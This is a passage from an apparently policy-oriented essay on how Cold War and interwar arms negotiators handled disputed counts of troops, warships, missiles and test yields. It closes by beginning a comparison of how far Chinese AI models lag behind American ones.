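NATO counted everyone who wore an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. NATO would have counted a man in army uniform who built railways, but the Pact might not have. Either rule could support a fair treaty if both sides applied it to both armies. The Pact's rule was harder to check, though, because an observer can see a uniform but has to find out what job its wearer does.

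Bowman uses a 1983 congressional report to break the gap down by country. About 80,000 of the disputed troops were Poles who, according to the Pact, did not count as active combat forces. Another 50,000 or so were Soviet soldiers, equivalent to more than four divisions, whom the East had not accounted for. The smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops could have come from definitions or from ordinary errors in Western intelligence. About half of the gap therefore seemed open to bargaining, since negotiators could, for instance, have excluded the Polish units and any similar units in NATO. They could not have resolved the Soviet discrepancy that way, because either Western analysts had overcounted or Moscow had underreported its troops.

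NATO's own figures weren't very firm. Its estimate of the Pact's ground troops was 37,000 higher for 1976 than for 1973. In a joint memorandum of May 1974, the CIA (1974) and the Defense Intelligence Agency raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area from 8,600 to 9,100, because they had earlier assumed, wrongly, that only some Soviet divisions had received extra tanks. France also kept some 58,000 soldiers in West Germany and refused to let NATO include them in its total. Including them would have changed the Western total by more than the missing Soviet divisions changed the Eastern one.

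In March 1978 both alliances broke their totals down further, which showed that they disagreed most about Soviet and Polish forces. In June 1980 they updated the figures, and the gap was still about 150,000. NATO then asked for figures division by division and for a longer discussion of the counting rules. The Pact replied that NATO was trying to find out how Pact forces were organised. It added, correctly, that NATO could not promise that the next set of figures would settle anything.

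More detail did not help because each side had compiled its subtotals under its own counting rule. The negotiators could compare two subtotals to see which army the difference was in, but not which soldiers caused it. To learn that, they would have needed something close to a list of units, which would also be useful to anyone planning an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this same trade-off between transparency and security.

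Walter Schütze, in a history of the talks included in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe* (Lellouche and Paolini, 1989), calls the argument absurd, partly because the numbers kept changing. The Soviet Union said it had withdrawn 20,000 men in 1980, and over the following years the United States added more than 40,000 to its forces in West Germany. These changes were too small to explain the gap, but they would soon have made any agreed baseline out of date.

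### What the Eastern archives show

In 2012 Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies, examined the Pact's policy in the talks using East German military records that had since become available. He finds that the Eastern side tried to preserve its military advantages while constraining the West German army. The Eastern proposals fit this well. The Pact wanted each country to cut in proportion to its share of its alliance's troops in the area. West Germany supplied nearly half of NATO's, so its army would have lost about 45,000 of the 91,000 men NATO was to cut. On the Pact's own figures, the Pact would have had to cut only 105,000 men in return, and on NATO's figures it would then have kept a lead of 157,000.

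Müller and Albert write more bluntly that the Soviets fudged the numbers of soldiers and tanks to make the two sides look equal. They also explain why the Soviets might have felt they had to. The Pact relied on larger numbers to make up for NATO's better tanks, technology and training. Once the talks had made equal numbers the standard, the extra tanks and men looked like superiority. A Soviet general could therefore sincerely believe that the forces were equal overall and still want to misstate the count.

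There is evidence that Soviet leaders did believe it. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records a closed meeting of Pact defence ministers in Warsaw that July. Dmitrii Yazov, the Soviet minister, told the others that the two alliances were more or less evenly balanced. He said the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks, but NATO's were better and the Americans had more aircraft. He had less reason to make propaganda when speaking privately to allies. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, also finds that Pact records show a balance much more favourable to the West than the West saw. According to Bluth, Soviet military leaders thought in the 1980s that the conventional balance was shifting towards NATO.

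Yazov also told the ministers that any figures they published had to be exact, because the other side already knew the Pact's numbers to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He warned that Western intelligence would notice figures that were too low and accuse them of lying, while on-site inspectors would discover any that were too high. He was talking about the Pact's forces as a whole in 1988, so his remarks do not prove that NATO had counted correctly in 1976. But if Western intelligence was usually anywhere near that accurate, it is unlikely to have been wrong by 150,000 men in the area it watched most closely. Different counting rules and Eastern concealment would then explain most of the gap, though the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

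### The battle of the missile booklets

While the Vienna talks made no progress, the two alliances began a much more public argument about nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe from 1983, and in the meantime to offer talks that might make some or all of them unnecessary. Talks on these intermediate-range forces opened in November 1981.

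The US Defense Department had published *Soviet Military Power*, a 99-page booklet on the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union answered early in 1982 with the 78-page *Whence the Threat to Peace*, as NZPA's *Rejoinder to Pentagon* reported at the time. NATO published *Force Comparisons* in May. Müller and Albert collected the totals that each side put forward.

| Who gave the figures | NATO | Soviet Union | What they counted |
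|---|---|---|---|
| A Soviet official, late 1981 | 1,031 | 1,055 | Missiles and bombers |
| US officials in reply | 924 | 2,480 | All the launchers they thought relevant |
| Soviet booklet, 1982 | 986 | 975 | Missiles and bombers, including British and French ones |
| NATO booklet, 1982 | 0 | about 1,200 | Warheads on the longer-range land-based missiles |

The Soviet totals came out nearly equal partly because of which weapons Moscow counted and how it compared them. Time pointed out that Moscow included West Germany's old Pershing I missiles, which had no warheads of their own and a shorter range than some Soviet missiles it left out. Moscow also counted a British Vulcan bomber, which was close to retirement, as equal to a Soviet Backfire, and a French land-based missile as equal to an SS-20, which had three times as many warheads and almost twice the range.

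NATO's zero was just as selective, because its booklet defined the category so narrowly that it contained only the Soviet missiles NATO wanted removed. The Soviets complained that this ignored British and French nuclear forces and American missiles at sea. The complaint was reasonable from Moscow's point of view, since a French warhead could destroy a Soviet city as well as an American warhead could.

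Unlike the data dispute in Vienna, this disagreement was about which weapons to count and how to value each one, and inspections would not have settled it.

Both governments were also writing for the public in Western Europe, where large protest movements opposed the new missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1983) warned that, if the talks stalled, NATO's ability to deploy the missiles could depend on which side people blamed. Müller and Albert report that some American officials regarded the talks mainly as cover for the deployment, and that Soviet officials hoped the protests would stop it. For such officials, a table that persuaded West German voters was more useful than one the other delegation could accept. The first American missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

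After the talks resumed in 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gradually dropped the demand to include British and French weapons. The American and Soviet governments then agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of these ranges, so they no longer had to decide how many Vulcan bombers equalled an SS-20 missile. The 1987 edition of the Soviet booklet counted more medium-range weapons on the Western side than on the Soviet side. It still called the balance an approximate parity, because the test was now whether each side could retaliate after an attack, rather than whether the totals were equal.

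### Why negotiating made the argument worse

Until the 1970s there was little dispute about the balance of conventional forces in Europe. Western observers mostly agreed that the Warsaw Pact was stronger, and they did not need Soviet confirmation. Müller and Albert argue that the Vienna talks created the dispute and that the missile talks created another. Each side argues for a definition of the balance that would help it bargain away the other's advantages and protect its own. A treaty also needs definitions and counting rules precise enough for lawyers, which brings out differences that politicians could otherwise leave vague. And governments that negotiate while they are still arming may exaggerate the differences, because these give them a public excuse to continue.

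On this account, the same talks later settle the argument once both governments decide to rely on agreement instead of more weapons. The first half of the theory fits the evidence well, but the second is harder to test, because one can always say that the governments had not yet made up their minds if a dispute drags on, and that they had if it ends. The Vienna talks never closed the gap. Müller and Albert accept that events outside the talks made the breakthrough on intermediate-range missiles possible, but they point out that both governments chose to negotiate when they could simply have stopped building. Soviet economic weakness may explain why Moscow wanted to stop, but not why the two sides settled on zero.

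### NATO sets its condition aside

For years the Pact had proposed that the Americans and Soviets begin with small withdrawals, promise not to increase their forces, and leave the disputed totals for later. NATO had refused because this left the final size of the Eastern cuts open. On 5 December 1985, NATO accepted the Pact's framework and dropped its demand for prior agreement on force levels. This was the best test of whether the dispute over the count was blocking a treaty.

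NATO proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave within a year. In February 1986 the Pact proposed that 6,500 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave. The proposals differed by only 1,500 American soldiers, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement.

The two alliances now disagreed about inspection. NATO wanted 30 on-site inspections a year, permanent posts to watch troops entering and leaving the area, and an exchange of figures on the remaining forces down to battalion level. The Soviet delegation called these demands exorbitant. It offered three or four posts, exempted the Soviet units that rotated through the area every few months, and refused to specify how its forces were organised. President Reagan called the Eastern draft "woefully inadequate", above all on verification (Reagan Library, 1986). The Soviet side answered that it could accept stricter checks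 only if NATO agreed to cut weapons as well as troops.

The offer conceded less than it seemed to. NATO no longer asked for agreed figures before signing, but its inspectors would have been counting Pact battalions about a year later. The Soviet Union would have had reason to refuse if it was hiding 50,000 soldiers, or if its generals simply did not want NATO officers in their barracks. The offer's failure therefore shows that a treaty needed more than NATO's willingness to sign without an agreed baseline, but it doesn't show that the count was unimportant.

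Schütze, in the history published by Lellouche and Paolini, judges that the dispute over data served above all to "cover up the deadlock". The Pact wanted a separate limit on the West German army, which NATO would not accept. The Pact softened this demand in 1980 but still wanted no country to supply more than half of its alliance's troops. NATO also resisted withdrawing equipment because it would have to ship it back across the Atlantic in a crisis, while Soviet divisions could return by land. Tiedtke, in *Militärische Planung und MBFR-Politik der Sowjetunion*, traces the difficulty to the military strategies of the two alliances, since both insisted that an agreement must not reduce their security and both understood security largely in terms of conventional forces. Bowman, an American air force officer, thought that an agreement would harm NATO, because NATO needed more soldiers and the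 quality of weapons mattered more than the number of troops.

But the dispute over the data was also a real obstacle, not only an excuse. From June 1978 both alliances accepted the same ceiling, and the 157,000 soldiers in dispute were one and a half times the total cut the Pact was offering. Western governments could not easily have told their parliaments to ignore a discrepancy that large.

If both sides had believed the Pact's figures, NATO would have had to cut 91,000 soldiers and the Pact 105,000, and NATO might have signed if the negotiators had also settled inspections and the limits on West Germany. Under NATO's figures, the Pact would have had to give up almost three soldiers for each one NATO gave up. It had refused to do that since 1973, and it had accepted the ceiling only on condition that NATO use the lower count. If the Eastern figures were honest, the dispute over the count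 blocked a deal that might have been possible. If they were false, Moscow knew it, and the real disagreement was about whether the Pact should give up its lead. The archives make the second explanation more likely, at least for the Soviet part of the gap, but they do not settle it. *Shadows of War* (Bluth 2020) starts from the view that historians had not yet fully understood what either side wanted from the talks.

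### The figures of January 1989

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for a treaty. On 30 January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its first detailed figures for both alliances. NATO had published its own the previous November. The figures covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals because new talks on conventional forces, due to open in March, would deal with that whole area.

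| | Pact's count of the Pact | Pact's count of NATO | NATO's count of the Pact | NATO's count of NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,660,230 | 3,090,000 | 2,213,593 |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 30,690 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 71,560 | 57,060 | 43,400 | 14,458 |
| Combat aircraft and helicopters | 13,444 | 16,475 | 11,950 | 6,396 |

The Pact now admitted to more tanks and guns than NATO had estimated, but it credited NATO with far more than NATO claimed to have. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* attributed much of the difference to counting rules. The Pact included naval and air force personnel, which helped its case because NATO had about twice as many sailors in the region. It counted guns from 75 millimetres upwards, while NATO started at 100, and it included light tanks. The Pact again counted aircraft by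 function, leaving out interceptors because their main job was air defence. NATO objected that Soviet interceptors could carry bombs and that their pilots practised ground attack.

American officials found some of the comparisons misleading, but one of them described the numbers as "in the right ballpark", according to Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. NATO was proposing that both sides come down to 95% of NATO's current level in tanks. On NATO's figures the Pact would have had to scrap 44 tanks for every one that NATO scrapped, and on the Pact's figures 20. The Pact's total cuts would have differed less, at about 35,900 and 30,300 tanks. The officials were optimistic mainly because the Pact had admitted to a large lead in the weapons needed for an invasion. An official quoted in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*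 made the same point while criticising the figures.

Moscow decided to accept unequal cuts before it published the figures, so the new count did not persuade it to change its policy. The change of policy made it easier to be honest, because once the Pact had decided to make a large cut anyway, it had little left to protect by understating its forces. Yazov's fear that inspectors would expose a false figure was another reason for honesty. That January, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics".

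In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that allowed each of them 20,000 tanks. Less than two years earlier, they had published counts of NATO's tanks that differed by more than 14,000, or 87% of the number NATO said it had. This disagreement was easier to settle than the one in Vienna over the Pact's soldiers, because it was partly about which vehicles to call tanks, and NATO was willing to let the other side check. But it was proportionally about five times as large.

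## How have negotiators agreed on limits despite disputed estimates?

The conventional forces treaty was one of several limits that rivals agreed on despite disputed figures. The other cases used different methods, each with drawbacks. Negotiators counted things that were hard to hide, looked for a formula to compare unlike weapons, settled on a number that nobody claimed was accurate, declared their own forces, or measured the disputed thing together.

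### Battleships by the ton and by name

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington naval conference by proposing that the naval powers immediately stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap many they already had. The US Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on policy, had recommended that the United States and Britain build up to 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 600,000, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hughes kept the 10:10:6 ratio but proposed about half the tonnage.

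He presented the proportion as a description of existing strength, but that strength depended on how the negotiators counted unfinished ships. The United States had many under construction, and its delegation wanted to count each one in proportion to the work completed. The Japanese delegation argued that a ship that could not yet fight added nothing to a navy's strength. By the Japanese count, the strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan stood at 147:100:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War. Nobody could hide a half-built battleship, so the delegations disagreed much more about the counting rule than about the facts.

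Japanese naval planners had calculated that they needed a fleet 70% the size of the American one to win a war in the western Pacific, while American planners insisted on no more than 60%. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% in exchange for a British and American agreement not to build new bases or fortifications in most of the western Pacific. Without nearby bases, an American fleet would have had to fight far from its docks and fuel, so the smaller Japanese fleet might have been as effective as a larger one.

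The treaty eventually allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. At 70% of the British and American limit, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equaled the tonnage of one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

The delegates accepted the ratio before agreeing how to apply it. Hughes's plan let each navy keep one very recent ship and would have made Japan scrap a second, the *Mutsu*, which Japan insisted was finished. The dispute caused a deadlock on 30 November, according to the naval history website Navy General Board. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and to restore the balance, the United States completed two more ships and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. The treaty therefore left the world with five more battleships than Hughes had proposed.

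The treaty then listed by name the ships to be kept or completed, as StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* points out. With a list, the negotiators no longer needed a general rule for when a ship was finished, and the three fleets didn't have to match the ratio immediately. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes that under Hughes's plan Britain would at first have kept about 600,000 tons to America's 500,000, partly because many British ships were older.

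The limits on aircraft carriers show how little the ratio depended on existing strength. Carriers were so new that the powers treated all those built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental and allowed their owners to replace them. But the World and Japan Database's text of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allows the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000, again exactly 60% as much.

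So the unit made the agreement easy to check, but the powers accepted it because they had bargained over bases and individual ships. Its main drawback was that it limited the size and guns of each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of warship, but not how many a navy could have. All three navies soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size.

### A yardstick for cruisers

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers as well. Britain and the United States had accepted parity in battleships, but they wanted different kinds of cruiser. Britain wanted about 70, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases, so it preferred fewer, larger ships with longer range and 8-inch guns. Equal tonnage would not necessarily have meant equal strength, because nobody had agreed how many small cruisers matched a large one. The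 two delegations spent most of the conference failing to address each other's arguments, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The conference failed, and Hall (1982), in a thesis on the naval treaties, describes Anglo-American relations afterwards as at their lowest point.

In April 1929 the new American president, Herbert Hoover, had his delegate in Geneva suggest a "yardstick", a formula that would compare cruisers by their displacement, age and guns. For example, a formula might count a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns at its full tonnage, count ships with 6-inch guns at three-quarters of theirs, and take 4% off a ship's value for each year of age. A ten-year-old, 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would then count as 6,000 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 2,700 tons, so it would take nearly four of them to equal the new ship. If the smaller guns reduced a ship's value by only 10%, it would take about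 three.

A formula of this kind makes the comparison explicit, but the two sides still have to agree on what to include and how to weight it. The Evening Post's *The American Fleet* (1930) reported that the original yardstick had ignored aircraft. The Americans had therefore prepared separate figures on the fleets' air strength in case another delegation raised the matter at the London naval conference that opened in January 1930. They had also compared manpower, and found 113,000 men in the American navy and marines and 101,000 in the British navy, excluding the dominions.

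The biggest change between 1927 and 1930 was in how many cruisers the British government said it needed. Ramsay MacDonald, who became prime minister in June 1929, accepted 50 instead of 70. By the autumn, the two governments mainly disagreed about whether the United States should have 18 or 21 heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns). *The US and Great Britain* (Deane, 2021) traces the later "special relationship" to these negotiations, although neither MacDonald nor President Hoover was seeking an alliance and Hoover's motives were unsentimental.

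The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 allowed the following cruisers:

| | Heavy cruisers | All cruisers, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15 | 339,000 |
| United States | 18 | 323,500 |
| Japan | 12 | 208,850 |

The treaty contained no general yardstick, but it set one exchange rate. The United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, like Britain, and a total cruiser tonnage within two tons of the British limit. The negotiators therefore seem to have chosen the rate to produce equality, rather than by estimating how many light cruisers could beat a heavy one.

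Political will produced the deal, and the yardstick mainly made it easier to describe as parity. Naval Gazing credits the general determination not to fail again and the collapse of the world economy, which strained every government's finances. The economic collapse explains the outcome in London better than it explains the Anglo-American bargain, most of which Hoover and MacDonald had settled before the stock market crash of late October 1929.

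Parity also did not necessarily mean smaller fleets. In August 1929 Senator William Borah, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted Britain to sink ships until the two navies were equal, according to Papers Past's *Formula Found*. He feared that an American buildup to parity would burden taxpayers and increase the incentive for war. Britain kept its 50 cruisers, and the United States had to build more ships to reach its limit.

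### Where 740 came from

The 1972 missile freeze, part of SALT I, had to include submarines that the Soviet Union was still building. The modern Soviet type, which Americans called the Y-class, usually carried 16 missiles. The United States could use satellites to count the submarines in the water, but not always those inside construction halls or the launch tubes each would have.

US agencies had already misjudged Soviet submarine production in late 1971, when they noticed that the yards were launching boats in an odd order and concluded that production was speeding up. It was actually slowing down because the yards were modifying the design. Early in 1972, *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council* warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the mistake had distorted the American offer. US officials had thought that a freeze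 taking effect on the date of signature would let Moscow have 43–45 modern submarines with 690–720 launchers. The real figures were probably 41 submarines and about 604 launchers, when the United States had 41 submarines and 656 launchers. An offer that looked generous in Washington would therefore have left the Soviet Union slightly behind in modern launchers. Moscow had also heard the inflated figures, through press leaks and from the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith.

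By the Moscow summit in May, the two governments had agreed to limit the Soviet force to 62 modern submarines and 950 launchers, but they disagreed about the starting figure. The Soviet Union had to dismantle an older launcher for each one it added above that figure, so a higher figure meant giving up fewer old missiles. Soviet negotiators said they had 48 modern submarines. Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Smith that the figure should be 41–43, which he said matched the real situation. He also argued that Congress would want to see the Soviet Union retire some of its old submarines.

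The American delegation proposed 740 launchers, and Smith (1972) explained the number in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms*. The CIA estimated that modern Soviet submarines had 608–652 launchers. Adding 100 on the older H-class (nuclear-powered) and G-class (diesel-powered) boats gave 708–752. Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the top of that range. It also suited the ceiling of 950, because the Soviet Union could trade in 209 old land-based launchers, which left 741.

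| Launchers counted | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Modern submarines, US estimate | 41–43 | 608–652 |
| Modern submarines, Soviet claim | 48 | 768 |
| Modern and H-class, US estimate | – | 638–682 |
| Modern, H-class and G-class, US estimate | – | 708–752 |
| All nuclear-powered submarines, figure adopted | none stated | 740 |

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records how Kissinger and two senior Soviet officials, Leonid Smirnov and Andrei Gromyko, argued about the number of Soviet submarines on 25 May. Kissinger said he did not believe the Soviets had 48, but he did not ask them to withdraw the claim: "If you like to say you have 48, that's your privilege." He suggested leaving the number of submarines out, or accepting a higher number that also covered the older boats. Smirnov replied that 740 had meant modern submarines only, but then agreed that it covered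 all nuclear-powered ones, including the H-class with its 30 missiles.

That left 60 or 70 missiles on the G-class submarines. Kissinger proposed to ignore these, but to count any modern missiles the Soviet Union put on those submarines towards the 950. The Soviet government accepted this the next day, and both leaders signed. The final text refers to 740 launchers "operational and under construction" but does not specify how many submarines carried them.

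When the Americans chose 740, the figure included the G-class and fell within their estimate. Excluding the G-class without changing the figure left it 58 to 102 launchers above the estimate, so by the American count the Soviet Union could add four to six submarines before it had to retire anything. But to go from 740 to 950, it had to give up 210 older launchers, or 240 if it wanted all 950 to be modern.

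Both governments could accept this error because they had already agreed on the ceiling and each could explain the result in its own way. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* predicted that Moscow would justify its larger number by adding nine British and French submarines to the 41 American ones. Washington would not accept that argument, and the agreement did not require it to.

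The freeze also benefited the United States, which was behind in launchers. Soviet yards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, and the United States could not have launched a new type before 1978. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a defence of the agreement, warned that without it the Soviet Union could have 80–85 such submarines within five years.

Many senators still disliked the unequal totals, and Congress asked that the next treaty give the two sides equal limits. Richard Perle, a former aide to Senator Henry Jackson, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle, 1987* (1987) that Jackson also thought it was a mistake to count launchers and say so little about the missiles inside them. Jackson correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would improve its missiles instead of digging more silos.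 The two sides also quarreled over compliance. In the CIA's *Aviation Week Article, 'Soviet Submarines Violate Pact'*, a US official said that Washington had had to demand that Moscow dismantle old land-based launchers it had agreed to give up in exchange for new submarines.

### Moscow declares its own forces

SALT II replaced the unequal freeze with equal ceilings. Paul Warnke, Carter's chief negotiator, told the American broadcaster WGBH that, according to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Brezhnev had overruled his military advisers to accept them. Under equal ceilings, a shared baseline would show how much each side had to scrap. In 1972 the Americans had supplied most of the figures for Soviet forces and even the names of the weapons. When Kissinger asked about the H-class, Smirnov replied by referring to the American classification of Soviet submarines. The United States now wanted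 the Soviet government to state its own numbers in the treaty papers.

Soviet officials found this difficult because secrecy applied inside their own government too. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, a former Soviet diplomat, apparently the ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, said that even top ambassadors did not know their country's military doctrine. A published table would give Soviet diplomats, as well as foreigners, information that the generals had kept to themselves. The two governments also disagreed about why they should share it. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987*, Nitze recalled that the Americans thought the depth of an agreement would depend on how much each side told the other about its forces and plans, while the Soviets preferred to warn that they would destroy anyone who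 attacked them.

Moscow eventually agreed. The treaty papers, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces, contain figures for both sides as of November 1978 and an update on the day of signature:

| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

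The ceiling was 2,400 at first and 2,250 from 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 104 launchers or bombers to meet the first limit and another 150 to meet the second. The United States would have had to remove 33 to meet the second limit. The two sides agreed to update the figures at meetings of a joint commission.

Detailed counting rules made it possible to check the declarations from outside. If a government had developed and tested a type of launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted, except those for tests and training. The parties settled hard cases one at a time. For example, the treaty wording in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* shows that they agreed not to count 177 old American launchers that were out of service and partly dismantled. With these rules, the parties gave up some accuracy to avoid arguments about individual launchers.

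The Americans probably learned little about numbers from the exchange, since their satellites could already count silos, submarines and bombers. The exchange was useful because it committed the Soviet government to a figure that the United States could compare with its own count. But the declared figures covered only what the two sides had agreed to count, so they did not settle the disputes about the Backfire bomber or missile accuracy, and neither side could send inspectors to check them.

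Later treaties added inspections, beginning with the INF Treaty of 1987, under which each side checked the other's declared missiles on the ground. START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, went further, with a memorandum of data accurate as of September 1990. The parties had to update it 30 days after the treaty took effect and then allow baseline inspections to help verify it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1991). A government could therefore sign on the basis of the other side's declaration because it would soon be able to check it, whereas NATO had long insisted in Vienna on agreeing figures before signing. This method required Soviet leaders to open their forces to inspection, which they had refused to do for decades, so it was available only once they had changed their minds.

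### How big was the bang?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with an explosive force above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), negotiators had written the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the limit, which the two leaders filled in at the Moscow summit. The negotiators needed no baseline because the same limit applied to every test by either side. But the two sides then disagreed for years about whether Soviet tests stayed below it.

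The United States estimated Soviet yields from distant seismometers. An explosion sends P waves, a type of compression wave, through the earth. Seismologists convert their strength into a magnitude, $m_b$, which is related to the yield $Y$ in kilotons by

$$m_b = a + b\log_{10}Y$$

American scientists could work out $a$ and $b$ for their own test site in Nevada, where they knew the yields. But the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more P-wave energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore produced a higher magnitude than an American test of the same yield, so the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields.

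Suppose analysts correct for this difference but make the correction too small by an amount $d$. They then overstate the yield by a factor of $10^{d/b}$. With $b$ at 0.75, a typical value, a Soviet test at exactly the legal limit would look like this:

| Correction too small by | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 204 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 277 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 377 kilotons |
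| 0.4 | 512 kilotons |

Early studies, some of which compared the western and eastern United States, put the difference between the two sites anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Seismologists later settled on 0.3 to 0.4 after using other waves that the deep rock affects less. For example, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used surface waves to check the P-wave estimates for the larger Soviet tests of 1976–82, and confirmed a large difference between the sites. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes argued in 1987 that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the Soviet Union was complying. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also found in May 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

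Critics suspected that the government had changed the science to save the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* says that a new correction in 1977 cut the estimates in half, and that the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests within a year. The critics had a point about the timing, because a government that knew how its rival calculated could test up to whatever the formula allowed. But the Soviet Union may also have been making fuller use of a legal limit, and the later studies of other waves supported a large correction without relying on Soviet good faith.

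The Reagan administration refused to seek ratification of the treaty as it stood because it thought its verification rules were too weak. In 1987 it began negotiating new ones with Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The two governments then agreed that each would measure one test at the other's site. This Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September.

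The United States preferred a hydrodynamic method. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Electrical pulses tracked how quickly the cable shortened, and scientists used this to calculate the speed of the shock wave and then the yield. Because the method worked so close to the explosion, it did not depend on how well P waves travelled to the other side of the world. Both sides also recorded the tests with seismometers, so they could compare the two methods. Soviet scientists later published yields for older tests. Ringdal (1989), of the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, compared some of these yields with the observatory's recordings and found that one type of seismic wave could give very accurate estimates.

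The new rules provided for hydrodynamic and seismic measurement of large tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after the leaders signed it.

It is less clear how much the experiment changed anyone's estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached its conclusion before either test took place. The experiment probably mattered more because it gave two governments that had already decided to cooperate a method they had tried together. Some critics thought the administration had stressed verification to avoid going on to a complete test ban. Both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime, so the dispute delayed ratification much more than restraint. To end the dispute, each government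 had to admit foreign scientists and their equipment to one of its most secret sites.

### Units that could be seen and counted

In all five cases the negotiators limited things that were difficult to hide. A battleship or cruiser took years to build in a shipyard. Missile submarines eventually had to leave their construction halls, and silos stayed where they were. Other countries could not observe the yield of an underground test directly, but they could record the explosion's seismic signal. Estimates could still differ, but new evidence could reduce the disagreement, and a government that made a false claim ran some risk of exposure. In AI, a large data centre is harder to hide than a trained model.

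Being able to count the forces was not enough to secure an agreement. The Vienna talks failed despite an equal ceiling and declared troop figures. Nobody there could identify the 157,000 soldiers in dispute, whereas the naval powers could list every battleship by name and argue about the *Mutsu* separately. The governments in the successful cases also wanted an agreement enough to offer something else in exchange, such as a few extra submarines or a promise not to build bases.

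The size of the disagreement seems to have mattered less than whether the parties had already fixed the final limit. In 1972 they disagreed about five to seven submarines out of an eventual 62, while estimates of Soviet test yields were at times wrong by a factor of two or more. Because the limit was already fixed in both cases, an error in the estimate could affect how the parties reached it or argued about compliance, but not the limit itself.

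What negotiators chose to count also determined where countries competed next. The navies turned to cruisers after 1922 because the treaty had not limited their number. After 1972 the Soviet Union more or less kept within its limit on launchers, but it put missiles with several warheads each in many of its existing silos.

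## How far behind the United States are China's AI models?

Analysts compare AI models by their test scores, because they can't weigh a model as negotiators in 1922 could weigh a battleship. They often express the result as a model lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level and the other country's best model matching it. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company first matches it in July, the lag is six months.

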